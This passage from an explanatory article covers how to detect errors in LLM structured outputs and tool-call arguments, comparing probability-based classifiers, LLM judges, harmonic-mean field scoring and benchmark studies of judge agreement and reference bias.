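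That can't be the whole explanation, because a classifier that used only token probabilities did nearly as well as the one that used text-recognition signals. The probability-only classifier used statistics such as the lowest probability and the spread, taken from two calls with different prompts, while the simple method used a single average. The probabilities evidently contain much more information about errors than their average does, but a developer needs labelled fields to extract it.

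Of the fields that the full classifier rated most reliable, 99.1% were right. A company could enter those automatically and send the rest to a clerk. But the test set contains only about 71 wrong fields, and Kumar works for the software company Perfios, so developers should repeat the measurement on their own documents.

Repeated runs are harder to compare when the output is a nested record, because two lists may differ only in wording. *STED and Consistency Scoring*, by Wang, Yu and colleagues, proposes a similarity measure for JSON that allows for such differences. Like any measure of agreement, it can't detect a mistake repeated across runs.

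### One judge for many fields

A judge can score a whole record at once, score every field in one call, or score each field in a separate call. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) found that a judge giving one score to the whole record systematically overlooked mistakes in certain fields. A judge that scored each field caught those mistakes, but it did much worse when it scored all the fields in one call than when it used a separate call for each. Separate calls cost more, and one company hit its provider's rate limits on records with over 50 fields.

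Goh and Mueller's method, CONSTRUCT, makes five judge calls in parallel and averages their results. Some calls score the record, some score each field, and some first list the suspicious fields. To turn *n* field scores *Sᵢ* into one score for the record, it uses the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/S_i}$$

In their example, an invoice dated 12 February 2024 is for $1,530.00, but the record gives the date as 31 February and the total as 1530.50. The four fields score 0.99, 0.03, 0.16 and 0.98. Their ordinary mean is 0.54, which looks tolerable, while their harmonic mean is 0.10. The harmonic mean lets one low field score pull down the score for the whole record, which is appropriate if a single wrong field makes the record unusable.

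The example is weak evidence for using judges, because code could catch both errors. February has no 31st day, and the string 1530.50 doesn't occur in the invoice. Goh and Mueller report that their scoring method detects errors better than existing techniques on four datasets, with outputs from models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. They work for Cleanlab, which offers this kind of scoring, but they published the code and datasets, so others can check the claim.

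### When the judge shares the error

The main objection to judges is that a model may miss errors in another model's output that it would have made itself. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six judges from several companies, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, score tool calls by five models. They compared the judges' scores with those of a program that had the correct calls. On hard requests, when the judges had no reference answer, their average agreement with the program ranged only from about 78% to 80%. Combining all six did no better than using the best one, which suggests that they tended to make the same mistakes.

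This evidence is indirect for field values, because the program checked the names of arguments and not their contents. The prompt also made full marks the default, which would push any set of judges towards the same scores. But changing the default to half marks improved agreement by at most one point for the three strongest models' calls, so the prompt doesn't explain everything.

Choosing a judge from another company may therefore help less than giving it a different task. DeRef changes the task by hiding the proposed value. Its deriver independently reached the same wrong value as the agent for 1% of the wrong arguments on ComplexFuncBench and 8% on FC-RewardBench. Kumar's first call to GPT-4o looks for each field in turn, while the second lists whatever values stand out in the document. Adding the second call raised AUROC from 91.1% to 92.8%.

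A wrong reference can also mislead a judge. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a user wants an alarm at 5 in the afternoon, and the reference correctly gives 17:00. When they changed only the reference's value to 15:00, all four judges rejected 17:00 and accepted 15:00, although the user's words were still in the input. Such complete reversals occurred in only 14 of 749 cases. But on the two benchmarks whose wrong calls came from real models, a false reference lowered acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 points.

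Ma and colleagues did not test frontier models as judges, and those may react differently. Verma and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement on hard requests was 84.6% without a reference and 78.9% with one, whether it was the right reference or one from an unrelated task. They interpret the drop as anchoring, but it seems more likely that Gemini became stricter whenever it was given a reference and made little use of its contents, since a judge that followed an unrelated reference should have rejected most good calls and scored far lower.

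A judge model's verdict is also a structured output, and a score of 0.98 satisfies its schema whether the judge is right or wrong. A second model that checks the judge has the same problem. The judge's scores can still be useful without being reliable in every case, as long as the developer has measured how often the judge raises false alarms and misses errors on a few hundred fields labelled by people. The judge also needs a value such as "cannot tell" for fields it can't assess.

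A judge can't confirm a fact that is missing from its input. It can check whether the customer asked about the lamp, but not whether the shop refunded the lamp last week. DeRef helps only with facts that are in the history. When its deriver writes that the history doesn't determine a value, the program could ask the user.

Ma and colleagues recommend sending high-stakes calls to a person or to a check that doesn't rely on the judge. In the refund call, code can check the order number and the amount, so the judge only has to check the reason. If it wrongly accepts "damaged", the shop's statistics will be less accurate, but the customer will still get the right amount for the right lamp.
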